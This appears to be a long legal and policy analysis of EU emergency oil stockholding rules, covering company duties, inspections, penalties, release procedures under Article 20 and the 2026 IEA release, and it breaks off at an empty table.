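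**Relief for a whole class of companies will sometimes help one that doesn't need it.** For example, an importer belonging to a wealthy steel group would have counted as independent under the 1973 bill, because the steel group has no stockholding duty. The importer would then have had several more years to build up stocks, although the group could presumably have financed the oil. The Federal Constitutional Court had hinted in its reasons that independence from large companies of this kind might also matter. The government declined to add that test, arguing that any importer without links to a refiner could be at a disadvantage. Its definition was easy to apply, and a drafter could keep it but exclude importers whose group has assets above a fixed limit.

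### Relief that works in practice

Delegation helps to make a duty proportionate only if somebody has the oil and the storage. Solvay said it had found no depot with enough free space and could not delegate abroad because oil products were scarce. The Bulgarian agency replied that nothing obliged Solvay to use a single depot or a single fuel. It pointed to one firm with room for 30,000 tonnes and another that had offered to store between 3,000 and 8,000. Even with both, at least 15,422 tonnes of the duty remained uncovered. The law allowed Solvay to delegate up to half of its duty, about 26,700 tonnes, to other EU countries, and to ask to replace some of the fuel oil with diesel or petrol. A refiner, Lukoil, had offered to hold 1,500 tonnes as fuel oil and the rest as diesel.

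On these figures Solvay could probably have complied, at some expense. The deadline is more troubling, because Solvay received the order on 5 May and had to have the stock by 1 July, 57 days later. Its existing tanks were far too small, and an expert told the court that it would have needed time to register a depot to store the oil itself. A separate energy law already required it to keep coke and diesel in reserve for part of the same period. A drafter could reduce the risk of a successful challenge by setting a longer notice period and deducting from the obligation any stocks that a company already holds under another law.

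If every depot in the country were full, a company in Solvay's position could delegate half its duty abroad but would have no lawful way to meet the other half. The 1973 German bill obliged the authority to reduce the duty when an unavoidable event made compliance unreasonably hard. Full depots might not count as such an event, especially if the company had started looking late. The law should therefore name a general lack of storage as a ground for relief and require the company to show that it asked for space in good time. If the state has an agency, it would be better to let the company pay the agency to take over the rest of the duty, because the country then still gets its oil.

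### Whether the state has to pay

The German court's remedies were a smaller duty or more time, and the EU court did not make its 2024 answer conditional on compensation. A law can therefore survive a court challenge without paying companies for the cost of holding stocks. Payment may still be useful where the duty would otherwise be too heavy for one group, or where the state wants companies to build storage quickly.

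Germany helped companies less directly, through a 1973 bill that exempted the additional stocks and their depots from two taxes on business assets. This cost public budgets 15 to 20 million Deutschmarks a year. The government reasoned that it should not tax firms for doing a task it had given them. The exemption was simple to administer, but it was worth most to companies with large stocks, so it did little to help independent importers compete.

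A change of system may leave companies with oil they bought only to comply. The 1978 bill required EBV to give priority in its first purchases to the stocks and depots of such companies if they wanted to sell. EBV would generally pay the market price, and the government expected the purchases to cost about 4 billion Deutschmarks in total.

An importer might buy 10,000 tonnes of diesel at €1,200 a tonne to meet its duty. If the state hands the duty to an agency a year later, when diesel costs €700 a tonne, the importer receives €7 million at the market price for oil that cost €12 million. Neither the 1971 nor the 2024 ruling gives it a right to the other €5 million. Paying the market price is defensible, because the importer would have kept the profit if the price had risen. But the importer had no choice about when to buy, so a fairer law would give early notice of the change and let it run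 down its stock in stages as the agency builds up its own.

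## Checking that the stocks exist and can be used

A legally sound stockholding duty can still fail if the tanks hold too little oil. Article 5 makes each state responsible for preventing such shortfalls, even where emergency and commercial oil share a tank. The directive sets out in detail what states must record and report, but it leaves most physical checks to national law.

### Registers and returns

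The Council of the European Union wrote five kinds of record into the directive.

| Record | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Register of ordinary emergency stocks | Site, quantity, owner and type of oil | Always up to date; full copy to the Commission within 15 days of a request |
| Summary of that register | At least the quantities and types on 31 December | Every year, by 25 February in the original text |
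| Register of specific stocks | Exact location of all specific stocks in the country, whichever state owns them | Always up to date; copy within 15 days of a request |
| Monthly return | Stocks on the last day of the month, in days of imports or consumption | Within 55 days of the end of the month |
| Annual report, for states with less than 30 days of specific stocks | How the state keeps the oil available and would control its use | By the end of January |

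The registers matter most in a crisis, because the government can use them to find out which depots to call. The annual report is the only one of the five that covers how the state would get the oil. At first, most states failed to send it or the yearly summary of the register, and in 2014 the European Commission wrote a checklist to help them with the annual report. Some of the people the Commission consulted thought the yearly reporting was an unnecessary burden.

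In May 2025, 12% of the EU's emergency stocks were in another member state, according to Eurostat's *Emergency oil stocks statistics* (2025). Each state's monthly return must show how much of its stock is in each foreign country, and whether it is there because a company delegated its obligation or because the state or its agency arranged it. The host country also reports the oil it holds for other states and their agencies. If one state reports 50,000 tonnes in Italy and Italy reports 40,000 for that state, the Commission can see that one figure is wrong. But comparing returns would not expose a ticket seller that had pledged the same oil twice, because the host country could report both pledges as genuine.

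The returns are also slow. EU states must submit March data by 25 May, for example, according to the IEA's *Monthly Oil Statistics (MOS) questionnaire* (2026). When the EU's oil coordination group, an advisory body of national representatives, held an emergency meeting on 4 March 2026, the most recent returns due covered stocks on 31 December. A Commission spokesperson said at about that time that all states had between 85 and 90 days of stocks, according to Коваленко's article *European Commission* on a Moldovan news site. States must notify the Commission immediately when they release stocks, and Hungary and Slovakia had done so for releases unrelated to the war. These notifications partly make up for the delay, but they do not reveal oil that a company has sold without telling its government.

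The return also covers only one day a month, while the duty applies every day. A company that owes 10,000 tonnes could keep 6,000 for most of the month and buy the other 4,000 just before the end. Its figure would be correct even though it had broken the law for weeks. National law should require daily stock records, which inspectors can compare with the company's purchases and deliveries.

### Inspections and reviews by the Commission

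An inspector at a depot can measure the level in a tank, test whether the fuel is still saleable and check who owns it. The law has to let inspectors enter without notice. It should also cover storage firms, since the company that must hold the stock often rents space in another firm's tank. EBV's inspections in Germany revealed a few irregularities, so inspections are worthwhile even where most operators comply.

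The directive requires stocks to be physically accessible as well as large enough. A full tank is of little use if the pump is broken or no trucks are available. The best check is a trial delivery of a few hundred tonnes. Similarly, a trial shutdown would be a better test of a compute owner's readiness than a written assurance. Trials cost money and interrupt normal work, so an authority might test a few randomly chosen depots each year instead of all of them.

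Under Article 18, the European Commission may review a state's emergency preparedness and, if it sees fit, the stocks themselves. Its reviewers have the right to see all relevant documents and enter every storage site. Within a week of the review being announced, the state must disclose any storage locations it has withheld. Officials from other member states may take part if the coordination group agrees. States must ensure that records are kept for at least five years, so reviewers can examine past months.

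These powers are broad, but the Commission has to coordinate a review with the member states and announce it. An Article 18 review is therefore better suited to finding weak procedures than to catching a company with missing oil. The Commission sends the outcome to the state concerned and may share it with the coordination group, but has no duty to publish it.

By November 2017, almost five years after the transposition deadline, the European Commission had not carried out any reviews of its own. It had decided with the coordination group not to duplicate the IEA's emergency reviews, so it took part in those reviews in 12 member states and followed three more as a "virtual" member of the team. It was not involved in reviews of the other 13 of the 28 member states. The Commission was considering its own reviews in the following months, particularly in the eight states then outside the IEA.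 It is unclear whether any have taken place since.

The Commission had doubts about how states had transposed the rules on availability, which led it to suggest that the rules themselves might not make clear what result states had to achieve. This criticism of Article 5 is fair, because "available and physically accessible" could mean that a truck can load the oil tomorrow or that a ship can collect it next month. The 2018 technical amendment did not clarify this. A national law can be more precise by setting a delivery time for each product, such as five days for half of the diesel.

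### What a storage firm may not do with a shared tank

Article 10(2) protects specific stocks, the finished fuels that a state or its agency owns, when they share a tank with other oil. The owner must prevent anyone from moving its share without prior written authorisation from both the owner and the authorities or stock agency of the country where the tank is.

Suppose a terminal in Rotterdam has 18,000 tonnes of diesel in one tank. The Irish stock agency owns 8,000 tonnes as specific stocks, one trader owns 6,000 tonnes, and another owns 4,000. On the natural reading of the rule, the terminal operator's position is as follows.

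| What the operator wants to do | Authorisation needed? |
|---|---|
| Load the traders' 10,000 tonnes onto ships | No, because 8,000 tonnes remain |
| Load another 500 tonnes for a trader whose next cargo arrives tomorrow | Yes |
| Pump the whole contents into another tank so that it can clean this one | Yes, even though no diesel leaves the terminal |
| Record a sale from one trader to the other, with the diesel staying where it is | No |
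| Replace old diesel with new while the level stays above 8,000 tonnes | No |

The second case is the important one. The rule requires the operator to get written consent from both the Irish agency and the Dutch side before lending out the agency's diesel. Without it, an operator might lend a good customer 500 tonnes overnight, expecting to replace it from a ship due the next day. If the ship were late and a crisis began, the agency would be 500 tonnes short.

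The rule does not guarantee that the agency can pump out all 8,000 tonnes. If the pump cannot reach the last 600 tonnes and the traders have already taken their share, the agency can remove only 7,400. States do not apply the 10% deduction when they count specific stocks separately, so their figures do not allow for oil that the pump cannot reach. The agency's storage contract should require the operator or the traders to own the layer at the bottom.

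Article 10(2) also does not cover oil that companies own. If the 8,000 tonnes were a trader's emergency stock, the trader would still be legally required to keep them, but the directive would not require anyone's signature before a sale. The government might learn of the sale only from an inspection or the next return, and could then do little except impose a penalty. A national law could extend the rule to company stocks, but this would add paperwork. A less burdensome option would be to alert the authority automatically whenever a tank held less than its emergency quantity.

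### Insolvency and seizure

If the Rotterdam operator goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot seize the Irish agency's 8,000 tonnes of diesel. Article 10(3) requires the Netherlands to give specific stocks unconditional immunity from enforcement, both in storage and in transport, even when another member state owns them. But if the staff leave or the electricity supplier cuts off the terminal, the agency will be unable to collect its diesel. Its contract should give it the right to enter the site and bring in another firm to operate the equipment.

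The directive does not give the traders' diesel this immunity. If a trader holding emergency stocks goes bankrupt, Article 12(3) requires the state to leave that oil out of its monthly return. For example, a state with 92 days of stocks, five of them owned by the bankrupt trader, would have to report 87, which is below the 90-day minimum, even though all the oil was still in storage.

The state then has to find three more days of stocks, perhaps when supply is short. A national law could give the state an option to buy an insolvent company's emergency stocks at the market price. The country would keep its reserve, and the creditors would have little reason to object because they would receive money in place of diesel. The option would work less well for oil pledged to a bank, unless the law also let the state buy it free of the bank's claim.

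### Penalties

Article 21 leaves the size of penalties to each state, and the laws of Sweden and Bulgaria differ considerably. Sweden charges by the day. If the company in the earlier example stayed 1,000 cubic metres short of petrol for a full year, at the same price and interest rate, it would owe SEK 1.64 million, or 25% of the missing fuel's value. If it had not reported the shortfall, it would owe about SEK 3.0 million, or 46%.

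Bulgaria's fine on the chemical company Solvay Sodi came to about 500 leva (€256) per missing tonne of heavy fuel oil. That was about half the oil's value, at an assumed price of €500 a tonne, and roughly five times the estimated cost of holding the stock for a year.

Both penalties therefore make a year without stocks more expensive than compliance. A single fine like Solvay's is also a deterrent to selling the reserve for a few weeks, for which Sweden's daily charge is less effective. But once a company owes the fine, it has less reason to replace the missing oil quickly than it would under a daily charge, unless the authority can fine it again. A drafter could combine the two by imposing a fixed fine for each missing tonne, then a daily charge until the company has replaced the oil.

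The Solvay case also shows the limit of fines. Solvay did not build the stock, so the country could claim money from it but still lacked the fuel it needed. If a state has an agency, the law could let the agency buy the missing oil or reserve it with a ticket, then recover the cost from the company. This would be slow if storage were scarce, as Solvay complained it was, but the money would go towards a reserve.

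The Commission can act against a state, but not directly against its oil companies. It reported that by 2017 it had opened two cases against states whose laws did not conform to the directive, in addition to 21 proceedings over late transposition. It later closed one of the two cases. The other had reached a reasoned opinion, the last formal warning before the Commission can take a state to the Court of Justice. The Commission had received only five complaints about the directive, but this is poor evidence of compliance because oil users are unlikely to know when stocks are missing.

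### States below the minimum

In July 2026, 13 member states held less emergency oil than the directive requires, according to *Krizne naftne zalihe u Hrvatskoj u srpnju ispod minimuma EU-a* (2026), a report on Eurostat figures by the Croatian public broadcaster HRT. Croatia had the least, at 75 days of net imports, followed by Malta with 76, Italy with 77, and Bulgaria and Cyprus with 78.

The table combines these figures with figures from Eurostat's *Emergency oil stocks slightly down; commercial stocks up in July 2026* (2026), earlier Eurostat statistics, and Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Emergency Oil Stocks to Last 3 Months*, which covers June 2022.

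| Date | States below the minimum | EU emergency stocks (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 8 | 101.1 |
| January 2024 | 3 | – |
| October 2024 | 5 | – |
| May 2025 | 3 | 108.6 |
| Start of 2026 | 5 | – |
| July 2026 | 13 | 103.5 |

The EU had more emergency oil in July 2026 than in June 2022, but more states were below their minimum. One reason may be that the EU's total minimum rose from 86.3 to 90.3 million tonnes in July 2022. Another is that a surplus in one country does not count towards another's duty.

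A state below the minimum is not necessarily breaking the law, because the directive lets states hold less for a time after an authorised release. At the start of 2026, before the IEA's March release, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Ireland and Latvia were the only states below the minimum, so at least eight of July's 13 must have fallen below it later. Croatia, for example, still had 92 days in January. HRT reports that Eurostat links the fall in EU stocks to the release, which is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the states that fell below later. It probably explains only part of the gap for Bulgaria and Cyprus.

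A state's figure can be low for two other reasons, even when no oil is missing. Ireland's may be too low if Eurostat's count leaves out its stocks in Northern Ireland. The reference year also changes every 1 July, which can lower a state's figure overnight. If a state had exactly 90 days of stocks on 30 June and its net imports had grown by 5% between the two reference years, the same oil would count as only 85.7 days on 1 July.

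The Commission has to convert each notified release into days of stocks and subtract it from the state's shortfall to find how much remains unexplained. A state with 78 days of stocks is 12 days below the 90-day minimum, so if it had released 8 days, it would still have 4 to explain. Eurostat's monthly count of states below the minimum does not subtract releases, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 13 were in breach. Publishing the authorised reduction next to each state's stock level would let them tell, without revealing where any oil is.

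The number of days also shows little about which oils are in the tanks. Between May 2025 and July 2026, the EU's stocks of diesel and similar oils fell by 2.5 million tonnes and its gasoline stocks by 0.6 million, while crude oil rose slightly. States with similar totals can differ in how much other oil is nearby. In Croatia, 54.9% of reported oil stocks in July were commercial, so companies had more oil in the country, but the government did not control it. Malta had no commercial stocks, and in May 2025 it kept 93.6% of its emergency oil abroad.

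Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Malta were among the five states with the lowest stock figures in July 2026. In 2017 they were also among the eight EU states outside the IEA, for which the Commission was considering its own reviews. This does not prove that a lack of reviews caused their low stocks, especially in Croatia, which met the minimum in January. But Bulgaria and Cyprus were already below the minimum before the release, so an Article 18 review could usefully start with them.

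## Writing the rules for release

Most of the states that fell below the minimum during 2026 had probably released oil, which Article 20 of the directive allows. The article sets out when a government may draw on its emergency stocks, whom it must inform and how it returns to the full level. National law has to provide ways to get the oil to users, and most of these depend on companies that can decline to take part.

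### What a state must prepare in advance

In a major supply disruption, a government must be able to release some or all of its emergency stocks "quickly, effectively and transparently" and to restrict consumption in line with the expected shortage. The Council of the European Union defined such a disruption as a substantial and sudden drop in the supply of oil to the EU or to a single member state, whether or not the IEA has acted.

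The definition contains no percentage, but a national law could add one, such as a 10% fall in deliveries over a week, so that officials would not have to argue about what is substantial. The monthly stock returns arrive too late for this, so the authorities would need daily figures from import terminals and refineries. The law should also let the minister act below the threshold when a larger loss is clearly coming.

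Each state must have a contingency plan at all times, and the organisation to carry it out. It only has to show the plan to the European Commission on request, so an outdated plan may go unnoticed outside the government. A usable plan would contain draft release orders, the names of officials who can sign them at weekends, and current contacts at every depot.

### Three routes to a release

Article 20 provides three ways for a state to go below the minimum.

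| | After an IEA decision | Without an IEA decision | Urgent or local case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision in force by the IEA's Governing Board | Supply difficulties that the Commission finds to be a major disruption | Particular urgency or a local crisis |
| Who decides on the release | The member state | The Commission authorises quantities that member states have put forward | The member state |
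| Consultation | The Commission can consult member states once it receives notice of the release | Before the Commission decides; within four days if a member state asks | None beforehand |
| Limit on quantity | What the state needs to meet its IEA obligations | What the states concerned have offered | What an initial response immediately requires |

After an IEA decision, a state may release its oil and must notify the European Commission immediately. The Commission should then consult the oil coordination group and recommend that member states in general release oil or take measures with an equivalent effect. In the preamble, the Council called it appropriate for governments to follow these recommendations out of solidarity. But they are not binding, so a state outside the IEA can keep its oil.

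On its website, the European Commission tells governments not to withdraw stocks before it has consulted member states, except in a very urgent situation. But after an IEA decision, Article 20 of the directive lets a state withdraw stocks before the consultation. A national law that copied the website's wording would delay a release that the directive permits.

The second route has more steps. Suppose a country uses 100,000 barrels of oil a day and a pipeline failure cuts its supply by 20,000. If on Monday 1 March 2027 it asks for a consultation, the Commission has to arrange one by Friday 5 March unless the country agrees to wait longer. The Commission then decides whether a major disruption has occurred. If it decides that one has, it must authorise the release of some or all of the oil that the countries concerned have put forward, but it cannot make another country offer any.

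The four-day limit applies only to the consultation, and the Commission has no deadline for its decision. By Friday the country is short of 80,000 barrels. It can cover that gap under the third route if it reports the amount immediately. But 2 million barrels, enough to replace the missing supply for 100 days, would be hard to describe as an initial response. The country would need the Commission's authorisation for most of that oil, unless it held more than the minimum. A state can sell a surplus without using Article 20, since the directive regulates only the stocks it requires.

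According to the preamble, urgent cases and local crises exclude those caused by oil prices, so a government cannot use the third route just to make petrol cheaper. They can include a gas supply failure that forces power stations to burn oil.

The IEA route is more flexible, because any Governing Board decision in force is enough. IEA members agreed in March 2026 to release 400 million barrels. In October, EU governments promised to speed up the release of 42.6 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *EU countries pledge to release 42.6 mln barrels of strategic oil reserves* (2026). The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jorgensen, did not expect supply security problems for the time being, but diesel cost about 35% more than in late February. High prices can therefore be the public's main complaint even during a lawful release. The promise came seven months after the IEA's decision, and Article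 20 sets no deadline for states to deliver the oil.

### The timetable for refilling

After a release by any of the three routes, the European Commission sets a "reasonable time frame" for returning stocks to the minimum. It must consult the coordination group, work with the IEA where appropriate, and take account of the international oil market. The directive sets no maximum period.

The length of the refill period strongly affects the market. A country with net imports of 100,000 barrels a day that is ten days below the minimum needs 1 million barrels that count towards its duty, so it has to buy 1.11 million because of the 10% deduction. Refilling in 90 days would raise its imports by about 12%, while refilling over a year would raise them by 3%. If many countries had to refill in the same 90 days, they would compete for the same cargoes and could prolong the shortage that the release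 was meant to relieve.

The Commission gives its timetable to the state, which has to turn it into dates for its agency and companies. A national law should therefore say who sets those dates. It should also avoid ending a release overnight, because a company that has lawfully sold oil would immediately be in breach.

### Oil stored for another member state

When there is reason to use the emergency procedures, Article 5(2) requires a state to "prohibit, and refrain from taking" any measure that hinders the transfer, use or release of emergency stocks it stores for another member state. The duty to prohibit extends beyond the national government's own measures, so the government would have to intervene if a port authority or regional governor blocked the oil.

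Belgium could not, for example, apply an export ban to diesel that a Belgian depot holds as part of Luxembourg's emergency stocks, or give Belgian hospitals priority to take that diesel. Article 5(2) does not protect Luxembourg's ordinary commercial purchases in Belgium, although the EU's general rules on the free movement of goods still apply to them.

Less obvious obstacles, such as the order in which a depot serves its customers, are harder to deal with. Suppose the depot holds 80,000 tonnes for Belgium and 20,000 for Luxembourg, and can load 2,000 tonnes a day. If it served Belgian customers first, Luxembourg would wait 40 days for its first delivery, even without an export ban. If it divided its loading capacity in proportion to the stocks, Luxembourg would receive 400 tonnes a day from the start. A drafter could require depots to divide capacity this way. The drafter could also exempt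 other states' emergency stocks from export bans, so that officials do not have to write the exemption during a crisis.

Some of Ireland's emergency stocks are in Northern Ireland. Article 5(2) binds only member states, so it no longer prevents the British government from withholding that oil. Ireland needs a separate assurance from the British government for those stocks.

### Selling and lending the agency's oil

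A release decision can take several legal forms, which differ most in how many people still have to agree after the minister has signed.

| Instrument | Who must act after the decision | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agency sale by tender | The agency invites bids; buyers bid, pay and collect the oil | Any possible buyer |
| Agency sale at a set price | The agency offers the oil; buyers accept, pay and collect it | Any possible buyer |
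| Loan | The agency and borrower sign a contract; the borrower collects the oil and later returns it | Any possible borrower |
| Lowering the obligation | Companies decide whether to sell | Every company |
| Direct order to deliver | The company delivers the oil; depots and carriers move it | Nobody, unless the law makes an exception or a court suspends the order |
| Limits on consumption | Sellers and users reduce their purchases; inspectors or police enforce the limits | Only users whom the law exempts |

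A tender lets the agency find out what the oil is worth. It takes longer than a sale at a set price, because companies need time to prepare bids and the agency has to compare them. The agency can shorten this by approving bidders and agreeing standard contracts in advance. The agency also has to set a minimum price. If the minimum is above the market price, companies may buy elsewhere, leaving the oil in storage.

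Setting a price is quicker but can lead to a poor bargain. Suppose an agency offers 50,000 tonnes of diesel at €1,000 a tonne when the market price is €1,100. Buyers gain €5 million, and they don't have to pass it on to drivers. They will also ask for more than 50,000 tonnes, so the agency needs a rule for dividing the diesel among them. Linking the price to the published market price on the day of delivery avoids most of these problems.

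Loans suit a short interruption, such as a refinery waiting for a delayed tanker. The borrower takes 10,000 tonnes now and returns the same quantity later, perhaps with a little extra as interest. The agency doesn't have to find a supplier to refill its stocks, and the borrower bears any change in price. If diesel falls from €1,200 to €900 a tonne before the oil is returned, replacing it costs the borrower €3 million less than it was worth at the time of the loan, and if the price rises to €1,400, replacing it costs €2 million more. The agency's main risk is that the borrower fails before returning the oil, so it should ask for a bank guarantee.

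Under all three methods, the buyer or borrower arranges transport. A contract should therefore set a collection date and let the agency offer the oil to someone else if they miss it.

### What happens when a government lowers the obligation

If a government cuts the stockholding duty from 60 days to 55, a company that supplies 50,000 barrels a day has to hold 2.75 million barrels instead of 3 million. The cut frees 250,000 barrels but does not require the company to sell any of them.

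If its own imports have fallen by 5,000 barrels a day, the company has a good reason to use the oil. The 250,000 barrels would let it serve its regular customers in full for 50 days. The release would prevent a shortage, even though no extra oil would appear on the open market.

If a company's imports are normal, its choice of whether to sell depends mainly on what it expects to pay when it has to refill. For example, a company that sells at €100 a barrel and must replace the oil after three months saves €1 a barrel in interest but spends 50 cents on handling. It gains if it can buy the oil back for less than €100.50.

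| Expected price in three months | Gain or loss from selling 250,000 barrels | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| €85 | Gain of €3.9 million | Sell |
| €100 | Gain of €125,000 | Either, since the gain is small |
| €110 | Loss of €2.4 million | Keep |

In a sudden shortage, oil for immediate delivery often costs more than oil for delivery in three months. A company can then profit by selling its stock and contracting at once for a cheaper replacement, so lowering the obligation releases oil without compulsion. This works badly when companies expect the crisis to get worse, because they may keep their oil. Keeping it may still be sensible for the country, since it would be available in a worse shortage, but the government no longer controls when it is used.

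A company that already holds well over the required amount, as Spanish companies did on average at the end of 2024, may not react.

The government has some influence over whether the company sells, because it sets the refill date. If the company has to buy back all 250,000 barrels in one month, when its competitors are also refilling, it will expect a high price and be reluctant to sell. Raising the duty by one day a month for five months would spread the purchases out to 50,000 barrels a month. The government could also grant the reduction only to companies that increase their deliveries, though it would then have to agree with each company on what its normal deliveries are.

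Whichever version a government chooses, it should measure the release by the fall in stocks. If the company's stocks drop from 3 million barrels to 2.9 million, it has released 100,000 barrels, not 250,000.

### What a direct order would change

A direct order removes the company's choice. The government could require it to deliver the 250,000 barrels over 25 days, at 10,000 barrels a day, even if the company expected the price to rise to €110.

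An order intended to increase supply has to set a company's total deliveries. Otherwise, a company that usually delivers 50,000 barrels a day could deliver 10,000 of them from its emergency stocks and import 10,000 fewer, and its customers would receive the same amount as before. The order would instead have to require 60,000 barrels a day for 25 days, with an exception for imports that failed to arrive through no fault of the company.

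The order has to name the product, the depots and the buyers, or at least a method of choosing them. It also has to set a price. The market price on the day of delivery would be fair to the buyers, but the company would lose €2.4 million if it later refilled at €110. The state could compensate the company or give it longer to refill. Without either, a company that happened to have accessible oil would bear a larger burden than its competitors, which is the kind of inequality that troubled the German Federal Constitutional Court in 1971.

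A company may still challenge a delivery order in court. If an appeal automatically suspended the order, even a weak case could delay delivery until the emergency had passed. The law could instead keep the order in force unless a judge suspended it, and require compensation if the company won. A halt order to a compute owner would also have to be binding during an appeal, because merely permitting the owner to stop computing would achieve nothing.

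States that rely entirely on company stocks have a particular reason to allow direct orders, because if a government can only lower the obligation, every company may lawfully keep its oil. It is doubtful whether such a government can release its emergency stocks "effectively", as Article 20 requires. A sensible law would start with a voluntary sale or a lower obligation, and allow a direct order if stocks had not fallen by a set amount within, say, a week.

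### Limits on consumption and priority users

If the missing supply does not return, stocks only postpone a shortage. Article 20 therefore requires states to have the power to limit consumption, either in general or for particular groups. It mentions giving priority to some users as one way to do this.

If a country uses 100,000 barrels a day, a 12% shortage leaves it with 88,000. Suppose emergency services, hospitals, food transport and other priority users need 20,000. If they receive all of it, the remaining users share 68,000 barrels instead of their usual 80,000, a cut of 15%. If the government also releases 6,000 barrels a day from its stocks, the cut for other users falls to 7.5%. A longer priority list makes the cut deeper for everyone else, so a government should decide on the list before each industry can argue for a place on it.

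The calculation also has to cover each fuel separately. Priority users mostly burn diesel, while private motorists use a lot of petrol. Cutting petrol sales will not help an ambulance service that needs diesel, unless refineries can change what they produce.

A government can enforce the cut at different points. It can order suppliers to deliver 15% less to ordinary filling stations, which involves few companies but leads to queues. It can give each driver a ration, which is fairer but needs a register and a way to check purchases. A per-visit limit is easy to announce, but drivers can return more often or go to another station.

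Under decisions of 1977 and 1979, the European Community could set a target for reducing oil consumption by up to 10% and spread the burden among its members. The Council repealed these decisions in April 2015 because emergency stocks had become the main response to a disruption. In its 2017 evaluation, the European Commission still saw a case for incentives for large consumers to use less in an emergency, leaving more for essential services. It also thought that making national rules more alike would fit with solidarity between states. Under differing rules, drivers near a border can avoid diesel rationing by filling up in a neighbouring country that has none.

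The Commission proposed only to encourage governments to share good practice, so each state has to design its own limits. States have less experience with such limits than with selling oil.

### Release rules in four countries

Germany, Ireland, Spain and Sweden use different instruments to release oil because they assign their stocks to different holders. Their release decisions also differ in how precisely they control what happens afterwards.

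In Germany, the economics ministry decides what to release and the agency, EBV, sells it. The ministry's ordinance of March 2026 covered fixed amounts of particular products, which EBV offers to its members first. A member that pays 10% of the contributions is offered 15,000 of the 150,000 tonnes of diesel first, but does not have to buy it. Naming the products is a good feature, because if the ministry had released only a number of days' worth of stocks, EBV could have met the figure with crude oil while drivers needed diesel.

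Under Spain's mixed system, the agency CORES can sell or lend oil, and the government can reduce the number of days of stock that companies must hold. After the spring 2025 release, companies had seven months longer than CORES to return to their normal duty. Spain would avoid much of the confusion about which duty applies if each order listed the resulting monthly duties for CORES and for companies.

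Ireland's act has a separate section for cases of "particular urgency", the phrase Article 20 uses for immediate releases. This is useful in a crisis because officials do not first have to work out whether they need the European Commission's authorisation. But Ireland's agency, NORA, holds some of its stocks abroad and some under tickets, so a release may require a foreign depot to load a ship or a ticket seller to accept that the conditions for using the ticket have been met. Drafting notices to both in advance would save time.

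Sweden has no agency with oil to sell or lend, so it depends on lowering companies' stockholding obligation or compelling them to act. The obligation is usually set once a year, which doesn't help in a sudden shortage, so a release has to change it during the storage year. Lowering the rate from 27.5% to 26% would free 3,000 cubic metres of diesel at a company that had sold 200,000 in the reference year. The company would need a formal decision before selling any of that diesel, or it would face the usual penalties for holding too little.

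Companies need little notice when a government lowers their stockholding duty, since the change only gives them more freedom. They need much more when the duty rises again, because they have to buy oil and may have given up the tanks to store it. A drafter could make the release take effect on publication and guarantee companies at least three months' notice before the first increase.

Parliament has a limited role in individual releases. A German ordinance is law the executive makes under an act of parliament, and Article 80 of the constitution requires that act to define the content, purpose and scope of the power it grants. Parliament therefore exercises much of its control in advance. Spain has also released stocks through orders published in its official gazette, without a new act each time.

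Selling stocks without a parliamentary vote is reasonable, because a vote beforehand could delay the sale by several days and a vote afterwards could not bring back oil that people had already burned. A report to parliament on the quantity, buyers and price would be more useful. But consumption limits restrict the whole population and may last for months, so the law could let them begin immediately but expire after 30 days unless parliament approved an extension.

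### What became of the 2017 finding

The European Commission found in 2017 that most member states had not fully implemented Article 20. It did not name the states or say which parts of the article their laws lacked. Lacking the power to ration fuel would be serious, but less so than lacking the power to release stocks, so the finding does not show how many governments would have been unable to act.

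The rest of the evaluation gave the problem little attention. It described the three release routes as if the necessary national powers were in place, and it concluded that the directive guaranteed appropriate mechanisms for release. None of the four changes it listed as next steps would have filled a gap in a national release law.

No infringement case about Article 20 appears to have been published since then. Some governments may have corrected their laws after private contacts with the Commission, or while amending them for other reasons, but the absence of a published case is not evidence that they did.

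Exercises may have revealed some of the gaps. The IEA runs one every two years to test how its members would handle a disruption. The European Commission took part in three between 2012 and 2017, using them to rehearse the procedure after an IEA decision and to coordinate releases with EU states outside the IEA. These exercises did not necessarily test the other two routes, under which a government has to act without an IEA decision, and they could not give a government a legal power that its national act lacked.

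By July the European Commission (2026) had begun a broader reform of the directive. In a consultation note seen by S&P Global, it wrote that "the EU must be prepared for longer-duration oil supply disruptions". Consumption limits and the refill timetable would matter more in a longer crisis than they do when a government makes a single release of a few days' stocks.

The proposal of 2 December 2026 would also provide for more refining in a crisis, according to Europa Press. Demosthenes Gaveas (2026) reports in HuffPost Greece that it includes strategic fuel stocks for defence and stronger powers for the Commission. Under the present Article 20, the Commission can recommend a release after an IEA decision but can otherwise authorise only what governments offer. Even if the Commission could require a release, each government would still need to be able to get the oil from whoever holds it.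 Unless the new law also requires states to show that they can do this, the weakness identified in 2017 could remain.

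## How the designs performed when stocks were released

Both agencies and companies released emergency oil in 2026, and states using each system fell behind on their promises. Hungary's agency made the fastest documented release, but Germany, which also has an agency, was among the states that promised in October to speed up their releases. The figures do not show that either system is generally faster, partly because most EU governments saw no shortage and had little reason to hurry.

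### The releases of 2011 and 2022

IEA members have released stocks together six times. In 2011 they replaced Libyan oil lost during the country's civil war, and in 2022 they released stocks twice after Russia invaded Ukraine, as the IEA explains. The 2022 releases totaled 182.7 million barrels, according to News On AIR's *IEA to release emergency oil reserves to stabilise global prices* (2026).

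Neither year helps much in comparing agencies with companies, because there is no good record of how quickly each delivered. But a release can last for years. In July 2026, Spain's agency, CORES, still listed the 2022 cut in companies' stockholding duty. A lower duty is easy to leave in place because it costs the government nothing, whereas an agency that has sold oil must find the money to replace it.

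### What governments pledged in March 2026

The sixth release was a response to the US-Israeli war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. On 11 March 2026 the IEA's 32 members unanimously agreed to make 400 million barrels available. Countries in Asia and Oceania were to start immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas at the end of March.

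By 15 March European members had promised 32.7 million barrels from government stocks and 74.8 million from stocks that companies had to hold, according to an IEA update (2026). Companies accounted for about 70% of the European total. Governments accounted for about 70% of the stocks promised worldwide, because the United States alone offered 172.2 million barrels of public crude.

A later country table from the IEA (2026) raised the worldwide total to 426 million barrels, including 28 million of extra production. The twenty EU states in the table pledged 91.7 million barrels, or 22% of the total. This is close to the European Commission's estimate of about 20%, reported in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission calls on Member States to coordinate measures*.

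| Whose stocks | EU states and their pledges (million barrels) | Total |
|---|---|---|
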